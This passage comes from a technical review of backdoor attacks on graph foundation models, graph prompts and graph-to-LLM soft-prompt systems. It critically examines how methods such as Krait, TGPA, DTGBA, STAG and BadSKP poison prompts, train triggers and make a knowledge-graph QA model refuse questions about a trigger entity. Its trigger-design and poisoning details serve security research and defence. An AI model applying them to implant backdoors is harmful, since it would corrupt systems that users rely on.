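| SAMGPT | PubMed | 100% | 100% | 33.33% | 100% |
| SAMGPT | Photo | 96.80% | 100% | 12.10% | 99.80% |
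| SAMGPT | Computers | 92.00% | 100% | 9.20% | 100% |

The large gap for a chosen class mostly reflects how the comparison was set up. The CrossBA figures in that column are again the "any class" figures divided by the number of classes. The published standard deviations are divided the same way, so the CrossBA figures were almost certainly calculated, not measured separately.

Only GFM-BA's attacker is allowed queries. Without them, the attacker would have to guess the class, as CrossBA's does, and the same calculation would reduce GFM-BA's 100% on Cora to 14.29%. A fairer test would allow CrossBA several triggers and the same number of queries. GFM-BA's rate on Computers with GCOPE falls from 94.40% to 78.54% when the attacker chooses the class, so some classes seem hard to reach even with 500 candidates.

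The "any class" results are better evidence for GFM-BA, which matches or beats CrossBA in all 15 cases without changing the encoder. The largest gaps are on Photo and Computers, where each test set has only 100 nodes and CrossBA's results vary widely between runs. On GCOPE and SAMGPT, Luo and colleagues also tested the two GCBA versions that aim at cluster centres, which did worse, at 26.8% to 94.8%. The comparison leaves out GCBA-natural, the closest earlier method.

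CrossBA also reduced clean accuracy more here than in the original tests, where the loss never exceeded six points. On MDGPT, clean accuracy on Cora was 42.4% with CrossBA and 60.9% with GFM-BA. On CiteSeer, it was 37.8% and 60.6%. GFM-BA leaves the model's weights unchanged, so its clean accuracy should match that of a clean model.

### Attacks on foundation models in 2026

Kumar and Mishra (2026), in *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, ran what they call evasion attacks on six unaltered models. The attacks did not aim at a particular class, and the paper measured the share of correct predictions that each one removed. Changing edges, features or text removed at least half the correct predictions on one or more datasets for three of the models.

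They also tested whether a single perturbation could transfer between graphs. They designed a vector on Cora, in the embedding space that the model shares across graphs, and applied it unchanged to PubMed. An unrestricted vector removed 76% of the correct predictions on Cora but only 6% on PubMed, no better than random noise. When they restricted the vector to 16 directions that the graphs had in common, it partly transferred, removing 51% on Cora and 22% on PubMed.

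GFM-BA needs no poisoning or fine-tuning stage, and its generator, trained on four graphs, works on a fifth. Yet Kumar and Mishra write that backdoor attacks need one of these stages, citing GFM-BA, and that no earlier attack had carried a perturbation across domains the way theirs does. They may have overlooked GFM-BA as a close precedent because it is called a backdoor attack.

Foundation models that align graphs with text may be harder to attack through the graph alone. In *Trojaning the Alignment*, Lin and colleagues re-tested CrossBA on three such models, and the attack moved an average of 42.12% of triggered nodes into the attacker's chosen class, often with a large loss of accuracy. They explain that the clean text pulls each node's embedding back towards its own class. Their attack, STAG, reached at least 92.4% in every test by planting matching triggers in the graph and the text,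 but it requires poisoned training data and a compromised text encoder. They did not test GFM-BA, so it is unclear whether a trigger on an unaltered encoder could overcome the influence of the clean text.

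## Graph prompts used as triggers

All-in-One prompts and many backdoor triggers are both small subgraphs attached to an input. *Krait* (Song, Singh and Palanisamy, 2024) bases an attack on this similarity. The attacker uses ordinary prompt tuning to train a second prompt that produces the target class, then uses that prompt as the trigger.

The encoder stays clean and frozen, and the attacker has no access to pretraining. They interfere when someone tunes a prompt for a task. They might run a tuning service or use a shared platform that accepts custom training code. They know the task's graph and labels, can relabel some training nodes, and can attach the trigger to test inputs. For the full attack, they must also be able to read embeddings and supply their own loss function. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* describes a related risk, in which users get the encoder from a trusted source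 but download a finished prompt from an open platform.

### Choosing which nodes to poison

The attacker attaches the trigger to a few training nodes and relabels them as the target class. To make the most of a small budget, Song and colleagues look for nodes that are already easy to misclassify. Their score, label non-uniformity homophily (LNH), uses only the labels of a node and its neighbours:

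$$h_v = (1-s_v)\sum_{y}\left|q_v(y)-\frac{1}{|Y|}\right|$$

Here $s_v$ is the share of neighbours with the same label as node $v$, $q_v(y)$ is the share with label $y$, and $|Y|$ is the number of classes. The first factor is large when the neighbours' labels differ from the node's own. The sum is large when the neighbours mostly share one label. For example, suppose there are three classes and the node belongs to class A:

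| Labels of the four neighbours | First factor | Sum | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, A, A, A | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| A, B, B, C | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| A, B, B, B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| B, B, B, B | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The attacker would poison the last node first. Message passing has probably already moved its embedding towards class B, so a trigger doesn't have to move it as far. Because the score doesn't require a trained model, choosing the nodes took less than a second on every dataset. The attacker can also leave out nodes with many neighbours.

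The score doesn't depend on which class the neighbours belong to. A node with four neighbours in class C would also score 1.33, even if the attacker's target class were B. Nodes with only one neighbour always score either zero or the maximum, so many candidates in a sparse citation network are likely to tie.

### Three ways to make the trigger

All-in-One turns node classification into graph classification. It cuts out each node's ego-network, meaning the node and everything within a fixed number of steps, and attaches the prompt to that. The attacker can add a trigger to the same small graph in three ways:

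- **Invoke:** the attacker runs an open-source prompt-tuning program on their own copy of the data, with many labels changed to the target class. The resulting prompt becomes a fixed trigger. They then add it to the poisoned nodes in the victim's training data. This takes two tuning runs but needs the least control over the victim's.
- **Interact:** the attacker creates both prompts in a single run. The trigger goes onto the poisoned nodes first, and the ordinary prompt then goes onto all the nodes. This requires a system that lets someone generate a separate prompt for a chosen set of nodes.
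- **Modify:** the order is reversed. The ordinary prompt goes on first, and the attacker adds the trigger to the prompted graphs of the poisoned nodes. This requires access to the prompts already in use.

Graph prompts used as triggers may have far more links than the single-edge triggers in GCBA and CrossBA. In the design by Sun and colleagues, a prompt node links to an input node if the sigmoid of their dot product exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues list a "cross-pruning rate" of 0.1. If this is the threshold, a link forms whenever the dot product is above about −2.2, which is probably true of most pairs. Song and colleagues also note that poisoned ego-networks usually have a higher average degree than clean ones. An attacker who could only publish papers or open accounts would struggle to create so many links, so access to the prompting system may be as important at test time as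 in training.

### The centroid loss

The attacker's basic objective is the usual sum of classification losses on clean and poisoned nodes. Song and colleagues add a term based on class centroids, where a centroid is the average embedding of the ego-networks with a given label. In their preliminary tests, prompt tuning moved poisoned nodes closer to the centroids of both the target class and the original class, but made the two similarities more alike. This works against the attacker, who wants the nodes to be much closer to the target. The full loss is

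$$L = L_{\text{tri}} + \frac{\alpha}{|V_p|}\sum_{j\in V_p}\max\big(0,\; \beta - \text{sim}(z_j,c_t) + \text{sim}(z_j,c_o)\big)$$

where $L_{\text{tri}}$ is the basic objective, $V_p$ is the set of poisoned nodes, $z_j$ is a poisoned node's embedding, and $c_t$ and $c_o$ are the centroids of the target and original classes. The defaults are $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1$.

For example, a poisoned node with similarity 0.8 to the target centroid and 0.5 to the original one has a penalty of 0.7, even though it is already closer to the target. The penalty reaches zero only when the similarity to the target is at least 1 higher than the similarity to the original, so training pushes poisoned nodes well past the class boundary.

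### Results with few poisoned nodes

The victim in the main tests was an All-in-One prompt on a graph transformer pretrained with GraphCL. Song and colleagues used the Cora, CiteSeer, Amazon Computers and Physics datasets. Physics is a co-authorship network of 34,493 authors. They tested one transfer within a domain, from CiteSeer to Cora, and two across domains, from Physics to CiteSeer and from Physics to Computers. The prompt and the trigger each had ten nodes, and tuning lasted ten epochs.

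In a one-to-one attack, the trigger makes the model assign nodes from the smallest class to the largest. This is meant to resemble hiding a rare category, such as loan defaults, in a common one. In an all-to-one attack, nodes from every other class are assigned to the largest class, and in an all-to-all attack, nodes from each class are assigned to the next class on a list. In each case the attacker poisoned 2% of the training nodes in the attacked classes, or 0.15% to 2% of all training nodes. The table shows success rates for the full attack, with the rates for randomly chosen nodes and no centroid loss in brackets.

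| Transfer | Trigger | One-to-one | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CiteSeer to Cora | Invoke | 100% (94.2%) | 100% (29.1%) | 6.7% (4.2%) |
| CiteSeer to Cora | Interact | 62.2% (42.2%) | 100% (99.9%) | 31.8% (42.4%) |
| CiteSeer to Cora | Modify | 59.6% (43.6%) | 100% (100%) | 31.9% (42.6%) |
| Physics to CiteSeer | Invoke | 100% (83.6%) | 100% (17.1%) | 8.8% (8.6%) |
| Physics to CiteSeer | Interact | 31.8% (23.6%) | 99.9% (98.0%) | 17.3% (15.9%) |
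| Physics to CiteSeer | Modify | 43.3% (21.2%) | 100% (97.7%) | 16.1% (14.2%) |
| Physics to Computers | Invoke | 99.5% (53.5%) | 100% (74.4%) | 25.3% (4.9%) |
| Physics to Computers | Interact | 31.1% (25.4%) | 99.8% (98.2%) | 18.4% (5.7%) |
| Physics to Computers | Modify | 38.1% (34.9%) | 99.6% (98.8%) | 17.8% (6.1%) |

On Cora, reaching 100% success required two poisoned nodes for the one-to-one attack and 22 for the all-to-one attack. A single-node trigger was enough to reach 100% in both attacks. On CiteSeer and Computers, clean accuracy stayed within about two points of the accuracy with an unattacked prompt.

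The figure of two nodes understates how many relabelled examples Invoke can use, because it leaves out the attacker's private tuning run, where Invoke can learn its trigger. For all-to-one attacks, Song and colleagues suggest relabelling 90% of the nodes in the attacked classes during that run. Interact and Modify have to learn their triggers from the poisoned nodes in the victim's run, which may be why they were much weaker with two nodes than with 22.

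The test was also small. The published one-to-one percentages on Cora are consistent with 45 triggered nodes in each of five trials, but this count is inferred.

Flipping rates are missing, which could matter for the Computers dataset. Without an attack, the prompt had 61.9% accuracy on it but an F1 score of only 28.3%. If that score is an average over classes, the model recognised the small classes poorly and may already have put many of their nodes in the largest class, which is the attacker's target. This would affect the weaker results more than those near 100%.

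The all-to-all attack mostly failed. It uses the same trigger for every class, so the trigger has to produce a different label depending on the node's original class. A trigger that sent every node to one class would be correct only for nodes from the preceding class on the list, or one class in seven on Cora. Song and colleagues also blame the node-selection score. A node from class 0 with neighbours in class 5 scores highly, but its target is class 1.

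### The loss matters more than the choice of nodes

Song and colleagues also tested LNH selection without the centroid loss. It did worse than random selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of transfer, trigger method and attack type. In the one-to-one Invoke attack on Computers, the success rate was 53.5% with random nodes, 43.2% with LNH nodes, and 99.5% with LNH nodes and the centroid loss. On CiteSeer, the rates were 83.6%, 78.8% and 100%.

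The centroid loss therefore seems to account for most of the attack's advantage. The loss was not tested with randomly chosen nodes, so it is unclear whether LNH selection helps when the loss is used.

The encoder's architecture somewhat affected attack success rates on Cora. With a GCN, the one-to-one Invoke attack fell to 86.9%, but random selection without the loss reached only 16.0%. The all-to-one Interact attack reached 94.1% with a GCN, slightly below the 98.2% for random selection. With a GAT, both attacks succeeded every time.

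### Without access to embeddings or the loss

In the black-box version, the attacker can't see embeddings or change the victim's loss function. The attacker uses Invoke to make a trigger with their own encoder, then adds it to the victim's training data. Song and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 10% of the classes under attack, which on Cora meant 9 nodes for the one-to-one attack and 96 for the all-to-one attack. The victim still used a graph transformer.

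| Attacker's own encoder | One-to-one | All-to-one | All-to-all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GCN | 41.3% | 98.4% | 30.3% |
| GAT | 26.7% | 71.5% | 6.2% |
| Graph transformer | 100% | 100% | 8.8% |

The attacker therefore does best by guessing the victim's architecture, at least when the aim is to move only one class.

These figures may overstate what a black-box attacker can do. The paper says this version omits the centroid loss, but it also gives values for $\alpha$ and reports LNH selection alone separately from the full attack. The attacker may have used the loss in their own tuning run, which would be allowed, but the paper doesn't explain this. With LNH selection alone, the rates for one-to-one and all-to-one were 97.8% and 90.7% on a graph transformer, and 43.6% and 44.9% on a GCN.

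### How closely a backdoored prompt resembles a benign one

Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to be alike. Song and colleagues measured it before and after prompt tuning, with and without a backdoor, to see whether the backdoor left a distinctive mark. Their local measure compares the features of each node in an ego-network with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_v^{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{|V_{s(v)}|}\sum_{u\in V_{s(v)}}\text{sim}(r_u,x_u), \qquad r_u=\sum_{w\in N(u)}\frac{x_w}{\sqrt{d_u d_w}}$$

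Here $V_{s(v)}$ is the set of nodes in $v$'s ego-network, $x_u$ holds the features of node $u$, $N(u)$ is its set of neighbours, and $d_u$ is its number of neighbours. The global measure replaces each node's features with the embedding of its whole ego-network, then compares neighbours in the original graph in the same way.

These measurements come from a separate attack with much heavier poisoning. The attacker poisoned half of the victim class's training nodes (10.5% to 25.3% of all training nodes) to bring success rates close to 100%.

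Both benign and backdoored prompt tuning generally lowered local homophily and raised global homophily. The exception was the transfer from Computers to Cora, where the prompt barely worked and global homophily fell with both kinds of tuning. A drop in local homophily is therefore poor evidence of a backdoor.

However, the two kinds of prompt can still be distinguishable when the changes are in the same direction. The comparison uses plotted distributions and doesn't measure how often a detector would confuse the two. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the poisoned nodes clustered near the edges of classes.

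The main experiments also suggest that triggered inputs resemble clean ones less as the attack becomes more effective. In the one-to-one Invoke attack on Cora, adding the centroid loss to LNH selection increased the average difference in local homophily between clean and triggered inputs from 0.2 to 3.0 percentage points. On Computers, the difference shifted by ten points, from −5.3 to 4.7. Song and colleagues describe the differences as slight, which fits Cora better than Computers.

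### Other kinds of prompt, and users who retrain

Krait depends on prompts that are subgraphs, and Song and colleagues tested it only on All-in-One. Many prompts aren't subgraphs. The survey *Graph Prompt Learning* (2023) also covers vectors added to node features and prompts that act in the encoder's hidden layers. GraphPrompt's vector acts only on embeddings the encoder has already produced, so an extra subgraph in the input couldn't be mistaken for its prompt. Song and colleagues argue that many other methods are special cases of All-in-One, but this doesn't show that the attack would work on them.

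Lin and colleagues, who designed the rival attack TGPA, make the same objection and add that Krait does not address users who retrain the prompt or task header on clean data. This gap is serious if the user downloads a finished prompt and adapts it, but it matters less if a dishonest provider runs the whole service, because the customer may be unable to retrain anything.

Prompt tuning can also produce triggers for victims who don't use prompts. CP-GBA, the attack in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, takes representative subgraphs from the target class and tunes them alongside a prompt so that they work under several training methods. The paper reports that All-in-One prompts produce better triggers than vector prompts, and attributes this to the similarity between prompt subgraphs and trigger subgraphs.

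The evidence for that explanation is weak. On Cora, All-in-One reached 95.5% and GraphPrompt, a vector method, 94.9%. Clean accuracy in the same comparison ranged from about 33% with GraphPrompt to 83% with a supervised GAT. Changing only how the attacker trains the trigger shouldn't change clean accuracy that much, so the victim's training method probably changed too.

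## Compromised prompts for a clean, frozen encoder

Krait uses a prompt as the trigger, so it only works with prompts that are subgraphs. TGPA (Lin et al., KDD 2025) separates the trigger from the prompt, so the prompt can be either a vector or a subgraph. The user downloads a compromised prompt and task header for an unaltered encoder. The attacker later attaches the trigger, a small subgraph, to the nodes they want the model to misclassify.

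In this attack, the user gets the encoder from a trusted provider but the prompt and header from an untrusted one. Lin and colleagues point out that graph prompts are hard to inspect because they consist of learned numbers instead of readable text. The attacker trains the prompt on a private, poisoned copy of the graph and releases only the result, so the attacker doesn't need to limit the number of poisoned nodes.

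### Why poisoning the task header was not enough

With the encoder frozen, an attacker could try to put the whole backdoor in the task header. Lin and colleagues tested this by adapting three attacks on supervised models. SBA attaches the same random subgraph to every poisoned node, while GTA trains a generator to fit a trigger to each node. UGBA also uses a generator, but makes the triggers resemble the nodes they attach to and selects which nodes to poison. In each case, they trained a clean prompt and header, then updated only the header on poisoned data. The results with GraphPrompt were poor:

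| Attack on the header | Cora, accuracy | Cora, ASR | PubMed, accuracy | PubMed, ASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 73.7% | – | 71.0% | – |
| SBA | 70.4% | 23.8% | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| GTA | 72.3% | 28.8% | 63.8% | 21.2% |
| UGBA | 72.2% | 28.9% | 70.4% | 17.3% |

The captions of the paper's first two tables reverse the order of accuracy and ASR. If those captions were right, the attacks would have succeeded 64% to 72% of the time. The main results show the same numbers with the correct caption, and Lin and colleagues write that no attack in this test succeeded more than 32% of the time.

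Even these rates may overstate the triggers' effect, especially on PubMed, which has only three classes.

Lin and colleagues blame the header's small size. With few or no trainable weights, it tends to fit either the clean nodes or the triggered ones. GraphPrompt's header only compares an input with the centre of each class. Updating it presumably means adding triggered nodes to the examples that define the target class's centre, as Lin and colleagues do with clean nodes when they simulate a user's fine-tuning. This moves the centre but not the triggered nodes. If those nodes still lie close to their original classes, moving the centre far enough to assign them to the target class will start to misclassify clean nodes too.

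The failure is less clear with other prompts and datasets. With GPPT on CiteSeer, the adapted SBA attack reached 63.6%.

Poisoning the user's data with triggers made for a supervised GCN doesn't work well either. In *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, such triggers succeeded only 19.6% to 38.2% of the time against GraphPrompt on PubMed, again close to what chance might give with three classes.

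### Fitting the prompt and the trigger to each other

TGPA first trains a clean prompt and header on the labelled nodes. Lin and colleagues argue that training everything together from the start tends to improve either the attack success rate (ASR) or accuracy while lowering the other.

A small neural network then generates a trigger for each node. It takes the node's embedding with the clean prompt applied and outputs the features of seven new nodes and the links between them. The network rounds each link to zero or one when it builds the trigger, but training uses the unrounded values so that gradient descent can adjust them.

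Finally, the attacker trains the prompt and header on poisoned data while improving the generator. Let $h$ be the frozen encoder, $f$ the task header, $v^p$ node $v$ with prompt $p$ applied, and $g_v$ the trigger for that node. The generator's weights are $\phi$. Without the term that protects the backdoor against later fine-tuning, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{v\in V_U} \ell\big(f^*(h(v^{p^*}\oplus g_v)),\; y_t\big)$$

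where $p^*$ and $f^*$ are the solution of

$$\min_{p,\,f}\; \sum_{v\in V_L} \ell\big(f(h(v^p)),\; y_v\big) + \sum_{v\in V_P} \ell\big(f(h(v^p\oplus g_v)),\; y_t\big)$$

$V_L$ contains the labelled nodes, $V_U$ the unlabelled ones, and $V_P$ the unlabelled nodes that the attacker poisons. The inner problem (the second formula) trains a prompt and header to classify clean nodes correctly and assign poisoned nodes to the target class $y_t$. The outer problem trains the generator to produce triggers that make that prompt and header assign as many nodes as possible to $y_t$.

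Solving the inner problem completely after every generator update would take too long, so the attacker updates the prompt and header five times, then updates the generator once while treating them as fixed, and repeats.

In GraphPrompt, a compromised prompt can make a trigger succeed where it would otherwise fail. Suppose embeddings have three dimensions, the victim's class has its centre at (0, 1, 0), and the target class has its centre at (1, 0, 0.5). A triggered node at (0, 1, 0.8) has a cosine similarity of 0.78 to its own class and 0.28 to the target class, so the attack fails. If the prompt multiplies the third dimension by four, the triggered node moves to (0, 1, 3.2) and the target centre to (1, 0, 2). The similarities become 0.30 and 0.85, and the attack succeeds. Clean nodes at either centre keep their correct labels.

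The prompt can therefore amplify a signal that the frozen encoder already produces for the trigger, and the generator can learn triggers that strengthen that signal.

Two details of the design make the attack easier in an experiment than in practice. The generator can give the new nodes any feature values, although features in Cora and CiteSeer are binary. The formulas also apply the prompt before attaching the trigger, whereas in a real attack the trigger would often already be in the graph when the user applies the prompt. The order makes little difference to GraphPrompt, which acts on the encoder's output, but an All-in-One prompt could link to the trigger nodes and change their effect.

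### Success rates before any retraining

Lin and colleagues pretrained a GCN with SimGRACE, a contrastive method that creates a second view by perturbing the encoder's weights instead of the graph. They tested three kinds of prompt. The table's header-only column gives the best result from SBA, GTA and UGBA. The fixed-trigger column gives results for a version of TGPA that trains the prompt but uses one random subgraph as the trigger for every node.

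| Dataset | Prompt | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, TGPA | ASR, header only | ASR, fixed trigger | ASR, TGPA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | GraphPrompt | 73.7% | 73.2% | 28.9% | 32.0% | 91.3% |
| Cora | All-in-One | 66.2% | 63.7% | 24.0% | 25.1% | 71.7% |
| Cora | GPPT | 74.4% | 74.4% | 47.4% | 53.2% | 81.9% |
| CiteSeer | GraphPrompt | 64.4% | 62.7% | 39.4% | 10.7% | 94.2% |
| CiteSeer | All-in-One | 62.0% | 61.0% | 28.0% | 49.0% | 75.0% |
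| CiteSeer | GPPT | 62.0% | 62.1% | 63.6% | 59.7% | 73.6% |
| PubMed | GraphPrompt | 71.0% | 70.4% | 31.4% | 21.5% | 88.3% |
| PubMed | All-in-One | 67.6% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 50.0% | 100% |
| PubMed | GPPT | 78.1% | 78.1% | 50.2% | 51.4% | 70.8% |

These results are for the full attack, including the term that protects against fine-tuning. On Cora with GraphPrompt, removing that term lowered the success rate only slightly, to 88.6%.

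The GraphPrompt results show that the attacker needs both a trained prompt and a trained trigger. On Cora, the GTA attack used a trained trigger with a clean prompt and reached 28.8%, while a trained prompt with a fixed trigger reached 32.0%. TGPA trained both the prompt and the trigger and reached 91.3%. Results were similar on the other two datasets.

GTA's weak result is surprising because GCBA-natural reached 98.5% on Cora with a single added node and an unaltered encoder. That attack used a different pretraining method and a trained linear classifier. In the TGPA tests, GraphPrompt pools the embeddings of everything within two steps of the node and compares the result with the class centres, which may dilute the trigger more. Lin and colleagues did not test GCBA-natural in their setting, so a better trigger might still work there without a compromised prompt.

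The GPPT results are less impressive. On PubMed, TGPA reached 70.8%, compared with 50.2% to 51.4% for the best alternatives. If a third of the nodes were already in the target class, TGPA would have flipped about 56% of the remaining nodes and the fixed trigger about 27%. On CiteSeer, TGPA beat the best header-only attack by only ten points.

The All-in-One figures also warrant some caution. The paper's description implies about 330 target nodes on CiteSeer and 1,970 on PubMed, but all ten All-in-One success rates on these datasets are whole percentages, which suggests rounding or a much smaller test.

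The training and test nodes may also overlap. The formal problem statement excludes test nodes when training the generator, but the later formula for the generator includes all unlabelled nodes. If the code follows the later formula, Lin and colleagues trained the generator on the same nodes they used to measure its success.

All these tests used 100 labelled nodes per class. Lin and colleagues call this a few-shot setting, but on Cora it means 700 labelled papers, about a quarter of the graph. The trigger is also large, with seven nodes, whereas an average Cora paper has four neighbours.

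The attack also worked on other encoders, but less well on Cora, where it reached 78.2% with a GAT and 72.1% with GraphSAGE, which samples neighbours instead of using them all. On PubMed, the rates were 87.7% and 74.5%.

To test the attack across datasets, Lin and colleagues reduced all features to 100 dimensions, pretrained the encoder on PubMed, and attacked prompts for Cora and CiteSeer. The attack success rates were 85.7% and 97.1% for GraphPrompt, and 81.9% and 82.3% for GPPT. Only the encoder was trained on a different dataset, because the attacker still trained the prompt and trigger on the user's dataset.

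### When the attacker can only edit text

Many graphs contain text, such as abstracts or product descriptions, and a language model converts each text to a feature vector. An attacker can write a new abstract but can't set its vector directly. TGPA's generator would be of limited use here, since it may output a vector that no readable text produces.

DTGBA, the attack in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (October 2025), attacks this kind of system. Its main target is GraphCLIP, a foundation model with a graph encoder and a text encoder. GraphCLIP's contrastive pretraining brings a subgraph's embedding close to the embedding of its written summary.

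GraphCLIP has no separate task header. Each class has a short written description, and the model predicts the class whose description has the embedding most similar to that of the prompted graph:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y\; \text{sim}\big(g(E, X+p),\; t(y)\big)$$

Here $g$ is the graph encoder, $t$ is the text encoder, $E$ is the edges around the node, and $X$ is the features of the node and its surroundings. The prompt $p$ is a single vector that the user adds to every node's features, and it is the only part of the model that the attacker changes. At test time, the attacker can also edit the node's text and the graph around it.

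To create the text trigger, the attacker asks a large language model to rewrite the victim node's text so that it keeps its meaning but looks as though it belongs to the target class. The attacker can ask for synonyms, the removal of unimportant words, or one sentence with new wording or syntax.

To build the structure trigger, the attacker collects existing node texts from the graph into what the paper calls a text pool. A small neural network selects the texts most suitable for the victim node, and another decides which of the trigger nodes to connect. Only one of these nodes, the bridge node, connects to the victim. The trigger's texts read naturally because the attacker chooses among real texts instead of searching for the best features.

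When the trigger is a single node, an attacker may only need to rewrite the victim node's text and link that node to an existing one. In a citation network, for example, a paper's author could edit the abstract and add one unusual reference.

DTGBA trains the prompt and the structure trigger alternately, much as TGPA does, but the language model that rewrites the text stays fixed. An additional loss is meant to separate the embeddings of triggered and clean nodes, because the prompt has few parameters and may otherwise not distinguish them well. But the formula as printed would pull the embeddings together, so it probably has a sign error.

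### How much the two triggers contribute

The tests used five or ten labelled nodes per class, far fewer than the TGPA tests. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. GTA and UGBA used three trigger nodes but could not optimise the nodes' features.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Accuracy, clean prompt | GTA | UGBA | DTGBA, three nodes | DTGBA, one node |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
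| Cora | 5 | 70.7% | 56.8% / 71.0% | 38.3% / 66.2% | 68.9% / 94.4% | 68.8% / 84.4% |
| Cora | 10 | 70.8% | 36.0% / 72.9% | 36.7% / 69.4% | 70.3% / 95.2% | 70.5% / 88.4% |
| CiteSeer | 5 | 71.8% | 49.1% / 60.0% | 48.6% / 60.4% | 69.7% / 93.9% | 69.4% / 79.1% |

The older attacks fail mainly because they damage accuracy. A prompt that cuts accuracy to 38% may be causing the model to assign many clean nodes to the target class, and an ASR of 66% would then be weak evidence that the trigger works. The same attacks worked well on GraphCLIP when the attacker could set the features freely.

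The size of the damage is uncertain because the paper's results differ. On Cora with five labels per class, UGBA's clean accuracy was 38.3% in the main results but 57.5% in the defence experiments when no defence was applied. DTGBA did better in both tests.

Success with one trigger node was lower partly by design. The attacker gave the backdoor less weight during training in order to preserve accuracy.

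The text trigger often seems to add little in the paper's measurements, although the paper presents the combination of text and structure as essential. On Cora, the most effective rewriting strategy raised the ASR by about 2% and accuracy by about 4%, compared with an attack that left the text unchanged. Replacing words with synonyms or deleting words slightly lowered the ASR. The structure trigger had the larger effect in the ablation tests.

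The text trigger may also change more than the instructions allow. In one example, the attacker wants a paper on sequence alignment to be classified as case-based reasoning. Both versions with a revised sentence add a mention of case-based reasoning. Automatic similarity scores between the original and rewritten texts averaged above 95%, but an abstract with one changed sentence can score highly even if that sentence changes the apparent topic.

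To measure this effect, the researchers trained a separate classifier on clean text alone. It assigned 39% of the rewritten Cora texts to the target class, but only 9% of the rewritten CiteSeer texts. Some of the attack's success on Cora could therefore come from text that resembles the target class, and a user might not consider every such prediction an error.

### Transfer to other graphs and to G2P2

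An attacker who publishes a prompt may not know which graph its users will apply it to. In the transfer tests, the attacker trained the prompt and structure trigger on one graph, then used them to attack another graph with the same classes. These tests use a larger version of Cora, with its classes regrouped to match CiteSeer's.

| Training graph | Test graph | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, DTGBA | ASR on the test graph |
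|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | CiteSeer | 64.6% | 63.4% | 89.0% |
| CiteSeer | Cora | 51.8% | 49.3% | 86.6% |
| Twibot-20 | Cresci-15 | 66.4% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Cresci-15 | Twibot-20 | 56.6% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

This is a harder test than the cross-dataset experiment for TGPA, because the attacker trains nothing on the user's graph. The citation results are more convincing than those on Twibot-20 and Cresci-15. Those two datasets contain Twitter accounts to be classified as bots or humans, and GraphCLIP's 58% accuracy is not much better than guessing on a two-class task. The paper dismisses high success rates for ordinary GNNs on Twibot-20 because their accuracy was near 50%, but much the same objection applies to GraphCLIP.

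DTGBA also worked against G2P2, another model that combines graphs and text. G2P2 inserts the prompt before the words of each class description, so the prompt changes the class embeddings instead of the node embeddings. With three trigger nodes, DTGBA succeeded 99.7% to 100% of the time on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed.

UGBA did almost as well as DTGBA on G2P2, with attack success rates of 95.7% to 100%, so older attacks do not always fail when the encoder is frozen. DTGBA's main advantage there was accuracy, which was 44.7% on CiteSeer, compared with 40.6% for UGBA. On Cora, even a clean prompt was only 37.8% accurate on five-class tasks, so without flipping rates it is hard to know how many predictions the trigger changed.

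### Prompts in larger attacks in 2026

Newer attacks often combine a compromised prompt with poisoned data. STAG, published by Lin and colleagues in August 2026, hides part of the backdoor in 20 learned vectors that a frozen text encoder processes before the words of each text. The text trigger is a fixed phrase in the node's text, and the attacker also attaches an eight-node graph trigger. The victim trains a graph encoder to match this text encoder on a poisoned graph, so the graph encoder doesn't stay clean, unlike in TGPA and DTGBA.

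This difference may explain why the text trigger matters so much more in STAG. Lin and colleagues measured how many attacked Cora nodes ended up closer to the target class's text than to their own class's. The share was 6% with only the graph trigger, 5% with only the text trigger, and 97% with the full attack. Training the graph encoder to match clean text creates the pull of that text, which also weakened CrossBA on these models. DTGBA's victim does no such training.

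STAG can also turn features into text by having a language model write five descriptions in the style of the target class. The attacker uses the one whose features are closest to those the generator produced. The text was almost as fluent as real node text by an automatic measure. However, all eight trigger nodes receive the same description, and a person looking at the graph might notice this repetition more easily than an awkward sentence.

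Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, report very high success rates from editing only node text, without changing the graph's edges. Their attack needs no compromised prompt, but the victim must train a model on the edited text.

Graph prompts also appear in systems that answer questions with a language model and a knowledge graph, which stores facts about people, places and other entities. Some of these systems retrieve the relevant part of the graph and use a GNN to turn it into a soft prompt, a vector that the language model takes as input along with the question. *BadSKP* (Lyu, Han et al., 2026) tests attacks on two such systems, G-Retriever and GNP. The trigger is an entity, such as Cornell University, and one aim is to make the model refuse to answer any question about it.

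A clean soft prompt offers some protection in these systems. Malicious instructions in the knowledge graph's text caused a refusal only 0% to 13% of the time. In a small test on G-Retriever, the model followed such an instruction when the researchers replaced the soft prompt with zeros or random numbers, but answered correctly when they restored it.

BadSKP overcomes this protection by adding up to 15 nodes whose text changes the soft prompt itself. With a clean, frozen prompt module, refusal rates were 93% to 100% on G-Retriever and 70% to 88% on GNP. When the attacker also controlled G-Retriever's module, the rate rose from 93% to 100% for Switzerland but fell from 97% to 87% for Cornell University. The attacker in these tests knew the whole system, including the language model's weights. With that knowledge, poisoning the knowledge graph was usually enough, so replacing a compromised prompt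 module with a clean one would still leave a user vulnerable.

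## What survives linear probing, prompt tuning and fine-tuning

A backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it still works after the user adapts the model on clean data. How much of it survives depends mostly on which part of the system the user retrains. The table lists the options roughly in order of how much of the system they change.

| What the user trains | What stays fixed | How the attack could fail |
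|---|---|---|
| A linear classifier on a frozen encoder | Every embedding, with or without the trigger | The classifier gives the target embedding a different label |
| A new prompt for a compromised, frozen encoder | The encoder's weights | The prompt moves triggered inputs away from the target embedding |
| The task header supplied with a compromised prompt | The prompt and the encoder | The class boundaries move past the triggered inputs |
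| The compromised prompt itself | The encoder's weights | The prompt stops amplifying the trigger |
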